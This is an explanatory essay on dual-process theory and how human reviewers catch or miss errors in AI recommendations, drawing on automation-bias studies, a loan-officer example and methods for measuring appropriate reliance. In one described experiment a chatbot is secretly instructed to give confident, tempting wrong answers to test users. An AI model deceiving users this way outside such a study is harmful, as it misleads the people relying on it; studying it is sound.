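# System 1, System 2 and AI recommendations: how people review AI advice, and why demanding extreme attention can backfire

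## The reviewer's task and the two kinds of thinking

In AI-assisted decision-making, software makes a recommendation and a person, the reviewer, decides whether to act on it. Researchers have studied this in fields including medical diagnosis, finance and forecasting. Organisations keep a reviewer because software makes mistakes that a person might catch. Reviewers often miss them, and a common explanation comes from dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). On this account, the reviewer accepts a bad recommendation because they judge it quickly and don't check that judgment with slower thinking. It is less clear than it seems whether the theory supports the obvious remedy of making reviewers more attentive.

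For example, a loan officer might be reviewing a bakery's application for $40,000 to buy a second oven. Above the file on her screen, the bank's scoring system recommends declining the loan. She can follow or overrule the recommendation, which may be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | She follows the recommendation | She rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **It is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
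| **It is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct decision: she catches the error |

Both kinds of error matter. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation never commits overreliance, but she's useless. If the reviewer declines the bakery's loan, the bank never learns whether the bakery would have repaid it, so she can't tell a correct refusal from a case of overreliance.

### A bat, a ball and the first answer

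The standard illustration of the two kinds of thinking is a simple arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people think of 10 cents. System 1 produces that answer, and checking it takes System 2. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x is 5 cents. In a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick attribute the mistake to how naturally $1.10 splits into a dollar and 10 cents, and to 10 cents being about the right size for an answer.

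The sum is one of three problems in a short test that Frederick gave to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). A third got all three wrong and 17 percent got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, only 48 percent got all three right. The arithmetic isn't the obstacle, because people do much better on a problem about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, where the banana costs 13 cents more. No tempting answer comes to mind for that problem, so they have to work it out.

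Part of Frederick's evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first was in the margins, where people who got the problem right had often crossed out 10 cents and written 5, but never the other way round. He also asked people what percentage of others would solve the problem. Those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, while those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92 percent. The people who got it wrong thought the problem was easier than the people who got it right did, which suggests that a reviewer may not feel uneasy at the moment she makes a mistake.

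### What the labels mean

The distinction is ancient, but its modern form in the study of reasoning dates from experiments by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans in the mid-1970s. Keith Stanovich introduced the neutral names System 1 and System 2 in 1999, in a table comparing a dozen or so competing theories, and he and Richard West used them again in an influential article in 2000. Osman's *A Case Study* (2013) connects the success of dual-process theories with Daniel Kahneman's 2002 Nobel address and his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

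The names System 1 and System 2 wrongly suggest two places in the brain. For this reason, Evans and Stanovich (2013) dropped them in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* and returned to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. System 1 is a label for a kind of processing that covers things as varied as emotional reactions, habits, and associations practised until they become automatic.

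Tables like Stanovich's grew long. System 1 was supposed to be fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and System 2 slow, conscious, rule-following and correct. Evans and Stanovich treat nearly all of these as typical features that often go together and need not. They keep very few as defining:

- System 1 processing is autonomous. Once the trigger appears it runs, whether or not the person wants it to, and it makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information.
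- System 2 processing needs working memory. It also involves what they call cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition apart from what one believes to be true, so that one can ask "what if?"

On this definition, speed and correctness are only typical features of the two kinds of thinking. For the loan officer, decoupling means asking what the file would look like if the recommendation about the bakery were wrong. She could spend a long time on the file without asking that.

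### When does slow thinking step in?

Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all favour a default-interventionist model, in which System 1 quickly produces an answer that stands unless System 2 intervenes. Steven Sloman proposed a rival model in 1996, in which both kinds of processing start together and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every problem. They describe people as "cognitive misers" who use System 2 only when a problem is difficult or new and they have a reason to care.

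Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who felt sure of their first answer spent less time rethinking it and changed it less often. This held even on tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

Two economists have put the basic idea into a formula, which helps to show what the case for more attention assumes. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, write the probability that a person chooses option x as

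P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / W + α × [1 if x is the best option, otherwise 0]

Here α is the probability that System 2 controls the decision, w(x) is option x's pull on System 1, and W is the sum of the pulls of all the options. Suppose the recommendation to decline the bakery is wrong, and following it has a pull of 0.9 against 0.1 for rejecting it (the numbers are invented). If α is 0.2, the officer follows the bad advice with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Raising α to 0.6 lowers that probability to 0.36, and in this model more thinking always reduces the chance of error.

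More attention always helps because Masatlioglu and Vu first assume that System 2 always finds the best option, though they later relax this assumption. If System 2 is fallible, the officer may still follow the bad advice after stopping to think, with probability r. Her chance of overreliance is then (1 − α) × 0.9 + α × r. With r at 0.5, raising α from 0.2 to 0.6 only lowers that chance from 0.82 to 0.66. With r at 0.9, extra thinking changes nothing, and above 0.9 it makes things worse. Because the effect of attention depends on r, the next step is to look at what people do once they start thinking.

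### Noticing a conflict, and what happens next

If System 2 monitors System 1, as the default-interventionist model holds, then something has to start System 2, and the model seems to have it start itself. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) proposes a three-stage model to fill this gap.

They use a well-known type of problem. A study included 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, a participant picked at random, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, speaks well and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he more likely a nurse or a doctor? The description suggests a doctor, but the numbers strongly favor a nurse. Nurses outnumber doctors 199 to 1, so the description would have to be 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses for the two to be equally likely.

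In the first stage, System 1 produces several quick answers, some sooner than others. "Doctor" comes to mind first and "nurse" soon after, because the numbers are too lopsided to need calculation. The second stage is a check for conflict between these answers. If the check finds no conflict, either because there is none or because the check missed it, the person accepts the first answer after a cursory look. If it finds one, the person thinks harder in the third stage.

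That harder thinking can take two forms. In decoupling, the person holds back "doctor", seriously considers "nurse", and may switch to it. In rationalisation, the person uses the extra effort to find reasons for the first answer and never properly considers the alternative. Both are slow, effortful System 2 thinking. The loan officer might notice that the bakery's cash flow looks rather healthy for a "decline", briefly feel doubt, and then spend ten minutes collecting reasons why bakeries are risky.

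To test the model, Pennycook and colleagues cut the problems down to the numbers and a single trait, such as "kind" for a person who is either a nanny or a politician, and timed the answers. People who gave the stereotyped answer took longer when the numbers contradicted it than when the numbers agreed, so they had noticed something, thought a bit more, and kept the stereotyped answer anyway. Not everyone noticed, as 17 to 18 percent of participants in the first two experiments showed no slowdown with extreme numbers, and 28.6 percent in the second experiment showed none with milder ones (700 against 300). These people chose the answer that the numbers favored only 5.8 to 11 percent of the time, compared with averages of 28 to 49 percent for all participants.

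Response time is a noisy measure, as Pennycook and colleagues admit, and a longer pause doesn't show what the person was thinking about. Still, the results point to two kinds of error that call for different remedies. Someone who missed the conflict would benefit from having it made visible. Someone who saw it and argued it away has already paid attention, and telling her to pay more may only lead her to a better argument for the same mistake. Pennycook and colleagues think the second error is more common on fairly simple problems.

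There is also older evidence for rationalisation. In Wason's card task, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and a rule: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, because a 7 with an A behind it would break the rule, but only around 10 percent get it right. Many choose A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. Evans and Stanovich report that people who choose this way cite the logic of the task as their reason, rather than the wording of the rule. Eye-movement studies fit with this, since people spend most of their time looking at the cards they end up choosing.

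Errors on the bat-and-ball problem are also hard to correct. Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants. Many of the studies were attempts to get people to reflect, but the wrong answer often persisted even when they did. Many people kept to 10 cents even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand studied belief in partisan fake news, where one would expect people to reason their way towards what suits them. They concluded that lack of reasoning explains this belief better than motivated reasoning does. In some settings, people go wrong mainly because they don't think, and more thinking should help, so we shouldn't assume that reflection mostly serves to defend first impressions.

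Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) applied the three-stage model to AI advice in *Thinking Twice*. They reasoned that if people answer a puzzle before they consult a chatbot, a disagreement between the two answers could create the conflict that triggers System 2. But their chatbot's answers were accurate, so the experiment can't show whether people would catch a wrong one.

### Objections to the theory

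Dual-process theory has serious critics, and some of what they say has stuck.

The most familiar complaint is that the features of the two kinds of thinking don't divide into two neat sets. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul raised it in 2009. In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or features give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, while a strict two-system theory would allow only two. David Melnikoff and John Bargh returned to the point in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). Bargh had long argued that "automatic" mixes up at least four properties: being unconscious, unintended, effortless and uncontrollable. An experienced driver who brakes at a red light does it on purpose but almost without effort, so the action doesn't fit neatly into either set.

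Evans and Stanovich largely concede this, and Evans (2008) had already called his own grouping of the features somewhat arbitrary. They reply that no theory needs all the features to occur together, and that one defining difference is enough. This answers the objection, but anyone who accepts it can no longer infer that a decision was automatic because it was fast, or that it was fast because it was biased.

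Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argue that there is only one kind of process, because intuition and deliberation both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich answer that two different mechanisms could both follow rules, and they point to experiments on syllogisms. In three of these, people accepted 71 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 56 percent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. In later studies, other researchers put people under time pressure or made them hold something in memory while they reasoned. People then relied more on belief and less on logic, as one would expect if these constraints had disabled one process and left the other working. If the constraints had only made the task harder, people's answers should have moved closer to guessing.

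Kruglanski wrote in *Only One?* (2013) that the default-interventionist model looks much like the single-process model it's supposed to refute. Pennycook and colleagues reply that Kruglanski's own account has the same two stages, since he describes people accepting a quick thought if it seems good enough, and searching further if they have the motivation and the capacity. Wim De Neys, in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models*, doubts that data can settle the dispute and would rather drop it. For judging a reviewer, he's probably right, because both camps describe a first answer that comes easily and a further search that takes effort and may never happen.

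De Neys raises a more interesting problem in his own research, where he argues that intuitions are often logical. People who give the stereotyped answer about Paul still slow down, and brain imaging shows activity in a region that researchers associate with detecting conflict, so they have registered the numbers in some way even while thinking quickly. In a study by Simon Handley and colleagues, people had to ignore the logic of conclusions and judge only whether they were believable, but the logic still slowed them down. Practice can also produce correct intuitions. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 versions of the sum, and those who learned to solve it did so as often by immediate insight as by working it through. But *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball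 problem* (Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, 2019) reports that most people stayed biased. Meyer and Frederick are sceptical of intuitive solutions, and reassess the evidence for them in an appendix.

The critics' complaint that the theory is untestable is fair for the general version. Pennycook and colleagues agree that a distinction between intuition and reflection predicts nothing by itself, and that only specific models such as theirs can be falsified. Calling a bad loan decision "a System 1 error" in hindsight labels it without explaining it.

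### Using the distinction to judge a review

The distinction between fast and slow thinking is useful as long as nobody takes "fast" to mean "wrong" and "slow" to mean "right". Evans and Stanovich call that the most persistent fallacy about the theory. They argue that whether quick judgments are any good depends on the environment. In a benign environment, people have had plenty of practice with cues that predict the outcome, and nobody is manipulating those cues. In a hostile one, the useful cues are missing, or somebody has arranged them to exploit people who rely on first impressions, as advertisers and supermarkets do.

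A loan officer who has followed hundreds of small bakeries through good and bad years may see in thirty seconds that a recommendation is wrong. A new colleague may spend fifteen minutes on the same file and end up more convinced of the wrong answer. A manager who saw only the time log would praise the colleague. To tell the two apart, the manager would need to know whether each had a real alternative in mind, and how often each is right when the recommendation is wrong.

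## What the theory predicts when an AI gives the recommendation

In the bat-and-ball problem, the tempting wrong answer comes from a person's own head. The loan officer finds hers on the screen, above the bakery's file, before she has formed a view. Dual-process theory is older than this kind of software, but it isn't hard to work out what it implies for her:

- Reviewers will form a general rule about the AI, such as "it's usually right", and apply it instead of checking each case. A rule takes one judgment, while checking takes effort every time.
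- They will treat a fluent explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. System 1 can judge how an explanation sounds, but following its argument takes System 2.
- They will check when checking is cheap or, as the three-stage model implies, when the advice clashes with an answer they already have.
- People who dislike effort will check less.

Researchers have tested all four, though seldom in a setting much like a bank.

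### Automation bias and the general rule

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can cause errors of commission, in which the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, the loan officer might overlook a forged bank statement because the scoring system didn't flag it.

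*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants and reports some very large effects. In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested scores. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. In another study, 30 physicians read heart traces with an automated diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85 to 42 percent among cardiology fellows and from about 86 to 27 percent among the others. Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists and the cardiology fellows erred more than half the time. In the mammogram study, experience reduced errors of commission, but errors of omission were similar in all groups.

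These numbers show that people follow wrong advice, but not that they apply a rule when they do. Better evidence for a rule comes from an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, also in the review, which varied the order in which people saw a system's strengths and weaknesses. People who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. Order shouldn't matter much to someone who judges each recommendation on its merits. Duan and colleagues also found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they don't usually do with human teammates.

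Such a rule could develop through repeated use. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) hypothesizes that when students repeatedly hand problems to an AI, doing so becomes a System 1 habit, and that trust speeds this up. The hypothesis would apply just as well to an officer on her four-hundredth file. The rule needn't match what people say about the AI, though. Radiologists in a study by Gaube and colleagues rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it.

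### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, came closer to a direct test. They ran three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses fixed in advance, on 1,372 participants in all. Each person got seven puzzles adapted from Frederick's test, most of them with ChatGPT available in a chat window that people could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, such as 10 cents on a bat-and-ball problem. It always answered confidently and gave a short justification.

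In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 79.8 percent of the wrong answers. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

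If people only followed a rule, they would accept right and wrong answers equally often. The gap between the two acceptance rates is therefore a rough sign of how much people judged each answer on its merits.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
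| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The gap was small without pay and feedback, and it disappeared with a 30-second limit. The apparent reversal in that row isn't statistically reliable. So the general rule describes most people's behaviour fairly well in these conditions.

The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on the one puzzle that each person had to do without the chatbot, and from 51.9 to 38.9 percent on the rest. Yet it didn't make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often, as one might expect if hurry disables System 2. Shaw and Nave pooled the cases from all three experiments in which someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer. In 19.7 percent of these cases, the person rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, and in 7.1 percent the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Under time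 pressure, those shares were 6.2 and 13.8 percent. Some hurried people evidently doubted the chatbot but didn't have time to work out the right answer.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. This is evidence against the idea that extra attention backfires, because people who had become generally suspicious would have rejected more right and wrong answers alike.

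However, Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which of them produced the gain, and the loan officer gets no feedback on the loans she declines. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. With wrong advice from the chatbot, accuracy rose from 30.7 to 45.5 percent. Wrong advice thus lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points in the ordinary condition and by 18.7 with pay and feedback. The figures without the chatbot rest on a single puzzle per person, which is too little to conclude that the harm grew, but there is no sign that it shrank.

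### What a quiz leaves out

It would be a mistake to quote the 80 percent figure as the rate at which people accept an AI's errors, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people tend to give anyway. People without the chatbot got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with that same answer, so many participants would have agreed with the chatbot even if it had no influence on them. The 80 percent also covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot, whereas the loan officer has the recommendation on her screen without asking for it.

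Bank files differ from these puzzles in other ways. Each puzzle had a single correct number, and people saw only seven of them, with little at stake. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, an error rate no bank would accept in a scoring system. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they used one kind of task in a single session, and that over a longer period people may learn to catch errors or stop trying.

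The design also mostly left out cases where the chatbot's answer conflicts with System 1's, which is when the theory predicts that people will start checking. If both answers are 10 cents, nothing prompts further thought. A chatbot that answered 37 cents would probably have fooled far fewer people, but Shaw and Nave didn't test that.

Other researchers have studied what people do when advice clashes with their views. In one study that Romeo and Conti reviewed, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to decide on teachers' contracts using an algorithm's scores. People were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch one, but they found no general automation bias. Studies of police officers and of mental health diagnosis also found that people accept advice that fits what they already think.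 Romeo and Conti aren't persuaded that this tendency can replace automation bias as an explanation, because it doesn't explain why the radiologists relied on AI advice they distrusted.

Both patterns fit the prediction that a clash sets off checking. If disagreement prompts checking, though, an officer who thinks bakeries are bad risks will examine the software's bakery approvals and accept its declines unchecked. She'll then miss the errors that she and the software share.

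### Surrender, System 3 and System 0

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They contrast this with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over one part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. They also add a System 3, which is automated, data-driven reasoning that happens outside the brain and responds to the user. They argue that System 3 can supply an answer before System 1 does, or remove the motive to use System 2.

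Surrender describes what happens in someone's mind, but Shaw and Nave measure it by the person's answer. They count it as surrender whenever someone opens the chat, gets a wrong answer from the chatbot and gives that answer. That would include a participant who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot agreed. In terms of the earlier formula, people may follow wrong advice because System 2 rarely takes control (a low α) or because they think about it and still get it wrong (a high r), and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

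It's unclear whether a third system predicts anything that two systems and a source of advice don't. Automation bias would already lead us to expect accuracy to rise with right advice and fall with wrong advice. The third experiment was partly meant to separate surrender from ordinary deference, because feedback should weaken deference in people who defer only because they think the AI is accurate. Feedback and pay weakened deference but didn't remove it. However, participants had only seven puzzles in which to unlearn a habit, so this result is consistent with either view.

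A clearer test would give people identical wrong answers from a chatbot and from a person. Shaw and Nave didn't make this comparison, and the studies that Romeo and Conti describe had mixed results. In a financial trust game with 319 people, participants relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI than on advice labelled as an expert's, even when it contradicted other information they had. In Gaube's study of 265 doctors, the doctors tended to look for confirmation of the advice whether they thought it came from an AI or a human.

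The distinction between surrender and offloading may be more useful than System 3 itself. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to predict that generative AI will reduce what students retain, unlike calculators and search engines, which left the reasoning to the student. The paper documents such a decline in mathematics. A similar decline would matter to a bank that expects its officers to stay good at judging loans. But the same prediction follows from the simpler idea that people don't learn what they don't work out themselves.

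In 2024, Chiriatti, Riva and colleagues put forward a rival proposal called System 0, in which AI extends human thinking by sifting large amounts of data before a person starts to reason. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Riva distinguishes it from the "System Zero" that Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, described about a decade earlier, which was software that works on people's instincts without their noticing. System 0 is supposed to work mainly with System 2, though poor design could give it the same bad effects as System Zero. Participants in the discussions behind *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) similarly worried that relying on such a system would leave people open to manipulation through developers' design choices.

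The idea of System 0 does highlight a problem that the three puzzle experiments didn't cover. Suppose the bank's software summarises the bakery's accounts and leaves out a profitable second shop. Reading the summary more carefully wouldn't help the officer notice the omission, because the evidence that would have raised a doubt isn't there. But ordinary dual-process theory also predicts this once the missing information is part of the description, and neither source reports an experiment in which System 0 and dual-process theory predicted different results.

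### Overreliance as a choice

Shaw and Nave grant that surrender can be rational, since deferring to a system that is usually better than you can be the best policy. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that a question for further work is when outsourcing thought is good. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had already built on that idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, often without being aware of it, and rely on the AI when checking isn't worth the effort, so overreliance isn't an inevitable weakness of the mind.

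Vasconcelos and colleagues don't put it in symbols, but a simple version would be that a reviewer checks when

p × d × B > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, B is what the reviewer gains by catching it, and c is the cost of checking. In an invented example, a bank's scoring system is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a check catches half of its errors. If an error costs the bank $2,000, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $50 to the bank. If the check takes $15 worth of the officer's time, the bank wants her to do it. But if catching an error is worth only $200 to her personally, in reputation or peace of mind, the check is worth $5 to her and she'll skip it. Her choice is sensible given her own incentives, but for the bank it is overreliance. If the bank buys a better system and p falls, she has even less reason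 to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

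They first varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, overreliance was higher on mazes of 25 by 25 squares than on mazes of 10 by 10. Drawing the route made no detectable difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the maze unaided takes a lot of work and following a line takes much less. Then they made the explanation harder to use by writing the route in words ("left, up, right"). This led to more overreliance than the drawn route and was no better than giving no explanation. When they instead turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

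In a study of 114 people, participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. Each person worked at both rates, one in each half of the session. Unlike Shaw and Nave, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback during this phase, so the effect didn't depend on people learning from their mistakes.

The danger with an account like this is that it can explain any failure to check by saying that checking must have taken too much effort. The last study partly addressed this problem by measuring how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between mazes that paid 100 credits and came with only the AI's answer, and mazes that paid less but also came with an explanation. The study adjusted the offers until the two seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy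 ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. They valued explanations more in much the same conditions where explanations had done more to reduce overreliance.

### What explanations do to reviewers

The maze results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the research on explanations. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to people but often don't improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. They cite one study in which explanations strengthened unwarranted trust and another in which complicated explanations added to people's mental load. Very simple explanations can also mislead, as Jacobs and colleagues found when they gave 220 psychiatrists wrong treatment advice. Offering several types of explanation didn't help reviewers spot wrong recommendations either.

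Riva says that users tend to process explanations through System 1. Communications of the ACM cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct, which is roughly what one would expect if people take an explanation as a sign of competence. Romeo and Conti report that 92 radiologists used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer, as a shortcut, looking at the highlighted areas and neglecting the others. The heatmaps seemed to help when the AI was right and to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, but the differences between the groups weren't significant, so this study is weaker support than it first appears.

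In the maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrelied on the AI no more when it gave written directions than when it gave only an answer. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation inspires trust. But a long string of lefts and rights is not very fluent, and a well-written paragraph about the bakery's weak cash flow might have a different effect.

Anyone who follows the drawn route into a wall knows that the AI has made a mistake, but most explanations don't reveal errors so clearly. If the scoring system gives high debt as its reason for declining the bakery, the officer can confirm the debt in a few seconds, but she still doesn't know whether that much debt is a good reason to refuse to finance this bakery's oven. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that they used perfect explanations, which real systems don't provide, and that many real explanations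 highlight only part of the basis for an answer. Their result therefore supports explanations that make errors easy to find, but is only weak evidence about explanations in general.

### People who dislike effort

David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people on average prefer to avoid mental effort, according to Communications of the ACM. People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure with a scale called need for cognition.

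In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people high in need for cognition did better on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. But they opened the chat less often, and when they did open it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. In that experiment, they seem to have avoided errors largely by not consulting the chatbot. In the pooled data from all three experiments, however, need for cognition and scores on a short intelligence test were both associated with rejecting wrong answers. Trust in AI was more strongly associated with accepting them.

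Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to matter less to people who enjoy thinking, because they would check the AI's advice anyway. They did not find this pattern on the hardest mazes, and suggest that these took so much work that almost everyone relied on the AI. In an exploratory analysis, they did find the pattern on the medium mazes. When Buçinca and colleagues tested steps that interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice, the people who already enjoyed thinking gained the most.

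The evidence moderately supports the prediction that people who dislike effort check AI recommendations less. But how much someone likes effort would be a poor basis for choosing reviewers, because most loan officers who enjoy a hard problem still won't spend an afternoon on each file.

### Lapse or choice?

The two accounts overlap more than their wording suggests. Dual-process theorists already describe people as cognitive misers, and Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that people weigh costs and benefits without being aware of it. An officer might also decide once, quite sensibly, that the scoring system is good enough, and then treat that decision as a general rule without reconsidering it. She might not notice when the rule stopped being a good one.

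The two accounts make different predictions for cases where nothing seems wrong. If overreliance is a lapse, the reviewer hasn't noticed a reason to think, so a reward for accuracy may not help her on the cases where she needs it. If it's a choice, a bigger reward should make her check the advice even when she has no particular doubt. The results from the maze bonuses favour choice, but people who see their pay jump from 1 cent to 50 cents halfway through a session get a very strong hint about when to try harder, which salaried reviewers don't get.

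The evidence on confidence, by contrast, suggests a lapse. Somebody who has chosen not to check should know that she hasn't checked, while somebody who has surrendered may mistake the AI's answer for her own. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. This doesn't settle the matter, since a person can knowingly rely on an AI and feel confident because she thinks it's good. A better test would be to ask reviewers which cases they had checked and compare their answers with a log of the documents they opened.

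The accounts also differ on whether telling reviewers to be careful helps. On the lapse view, a reminder might make reviewers doubt a recommendation when the case itself didn't. On the choice view, a reminder should do nothing unless it changes what the reviewer believes about the chance of error, the effort of checking or the reward. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people select job candidates with an AI's help. Those who learned that the AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Stressing to participants that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect. The choice view easily explains why the warning worked, because learning that the AI makes mistakes raises p. It has more trouble explaining why stressing responsibility didn't have a significant effect, since that ought to raise B, unless people in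 an experiment don't expect to suffer for a bad hire.

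## Measuring whether reviewers catch the AI's errors

A warning may make loan officers check more thoroughly, as it did in Kupfer's experiment, but the bank also needs to know whether they catch more errors and how much good advice they reject. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. To show this, the bank has to compare its officers' decisions with those the scoring system would have produced without them.

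### What to count

The bank should measure the review before changing it, or it won't be able to tell whether the change helped.

1. Collect cases for which the bank knows the right answer.
2. For at least some of them, have the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the AI's.
3. Count the wrong recommendations she followed, as a share of all the wrong ones. Separately, count the right recommendations she rejected, as a share of all the right ones.
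4. On the same cases, score the AI alone, the reviewer alone and the two together.
5. Use the two shares to work out whether she has trouble telling good advice from bad, or is too willing or too reluctant to reject it.

When a bank declines a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. To check these decisions, a panel of senior officers could judge a sample of the files without seeing the AI's recommendation, or the bank could plant wrong recommendations in cases where it already knows the right answer.

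The third step requires two numbers because a single score can be very misleading. Suppose the scoring system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An officer who follows every recommendation catches no errors, yet 95 percent of her decisions are right. Her colleague catches 25 of the errors but also rejects about 63 right recommendations, so only 91 percent of her decisions are right. A manager who looked at accuracy, or at how often each officer agreed with the system, would prefer the first officer. But if a missed error costs the bank more than about two and a half times as much as a false rejection, the colleague saves the bank money compared with the first officer, whose decisions are the same as the system's.

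*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen of them reported accuracy and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, usually alongside better measures. Raees and Papangelis warn that neither figure shows whether people relied on the right advice. Questionnaires about trust don't show it either, since people can follow advice they distrust.

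A score that counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice as successes can rise even if people catch no more of the AI's errors. When most advice is right, people can raise the score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and the study found no evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

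### The reviewer's own answer

If the officer declines the bakery after the system recommends declining it, she may have deferred to the system or she may have thought so all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these possibilities by having people answer, see the advice and then answer again. They score only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

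| First answer | AI's advice | She switches to the AI's answer | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in the first row where the reviewer switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in the second row where she keeps her own. A perfect reviewer would score 100 percent on both.

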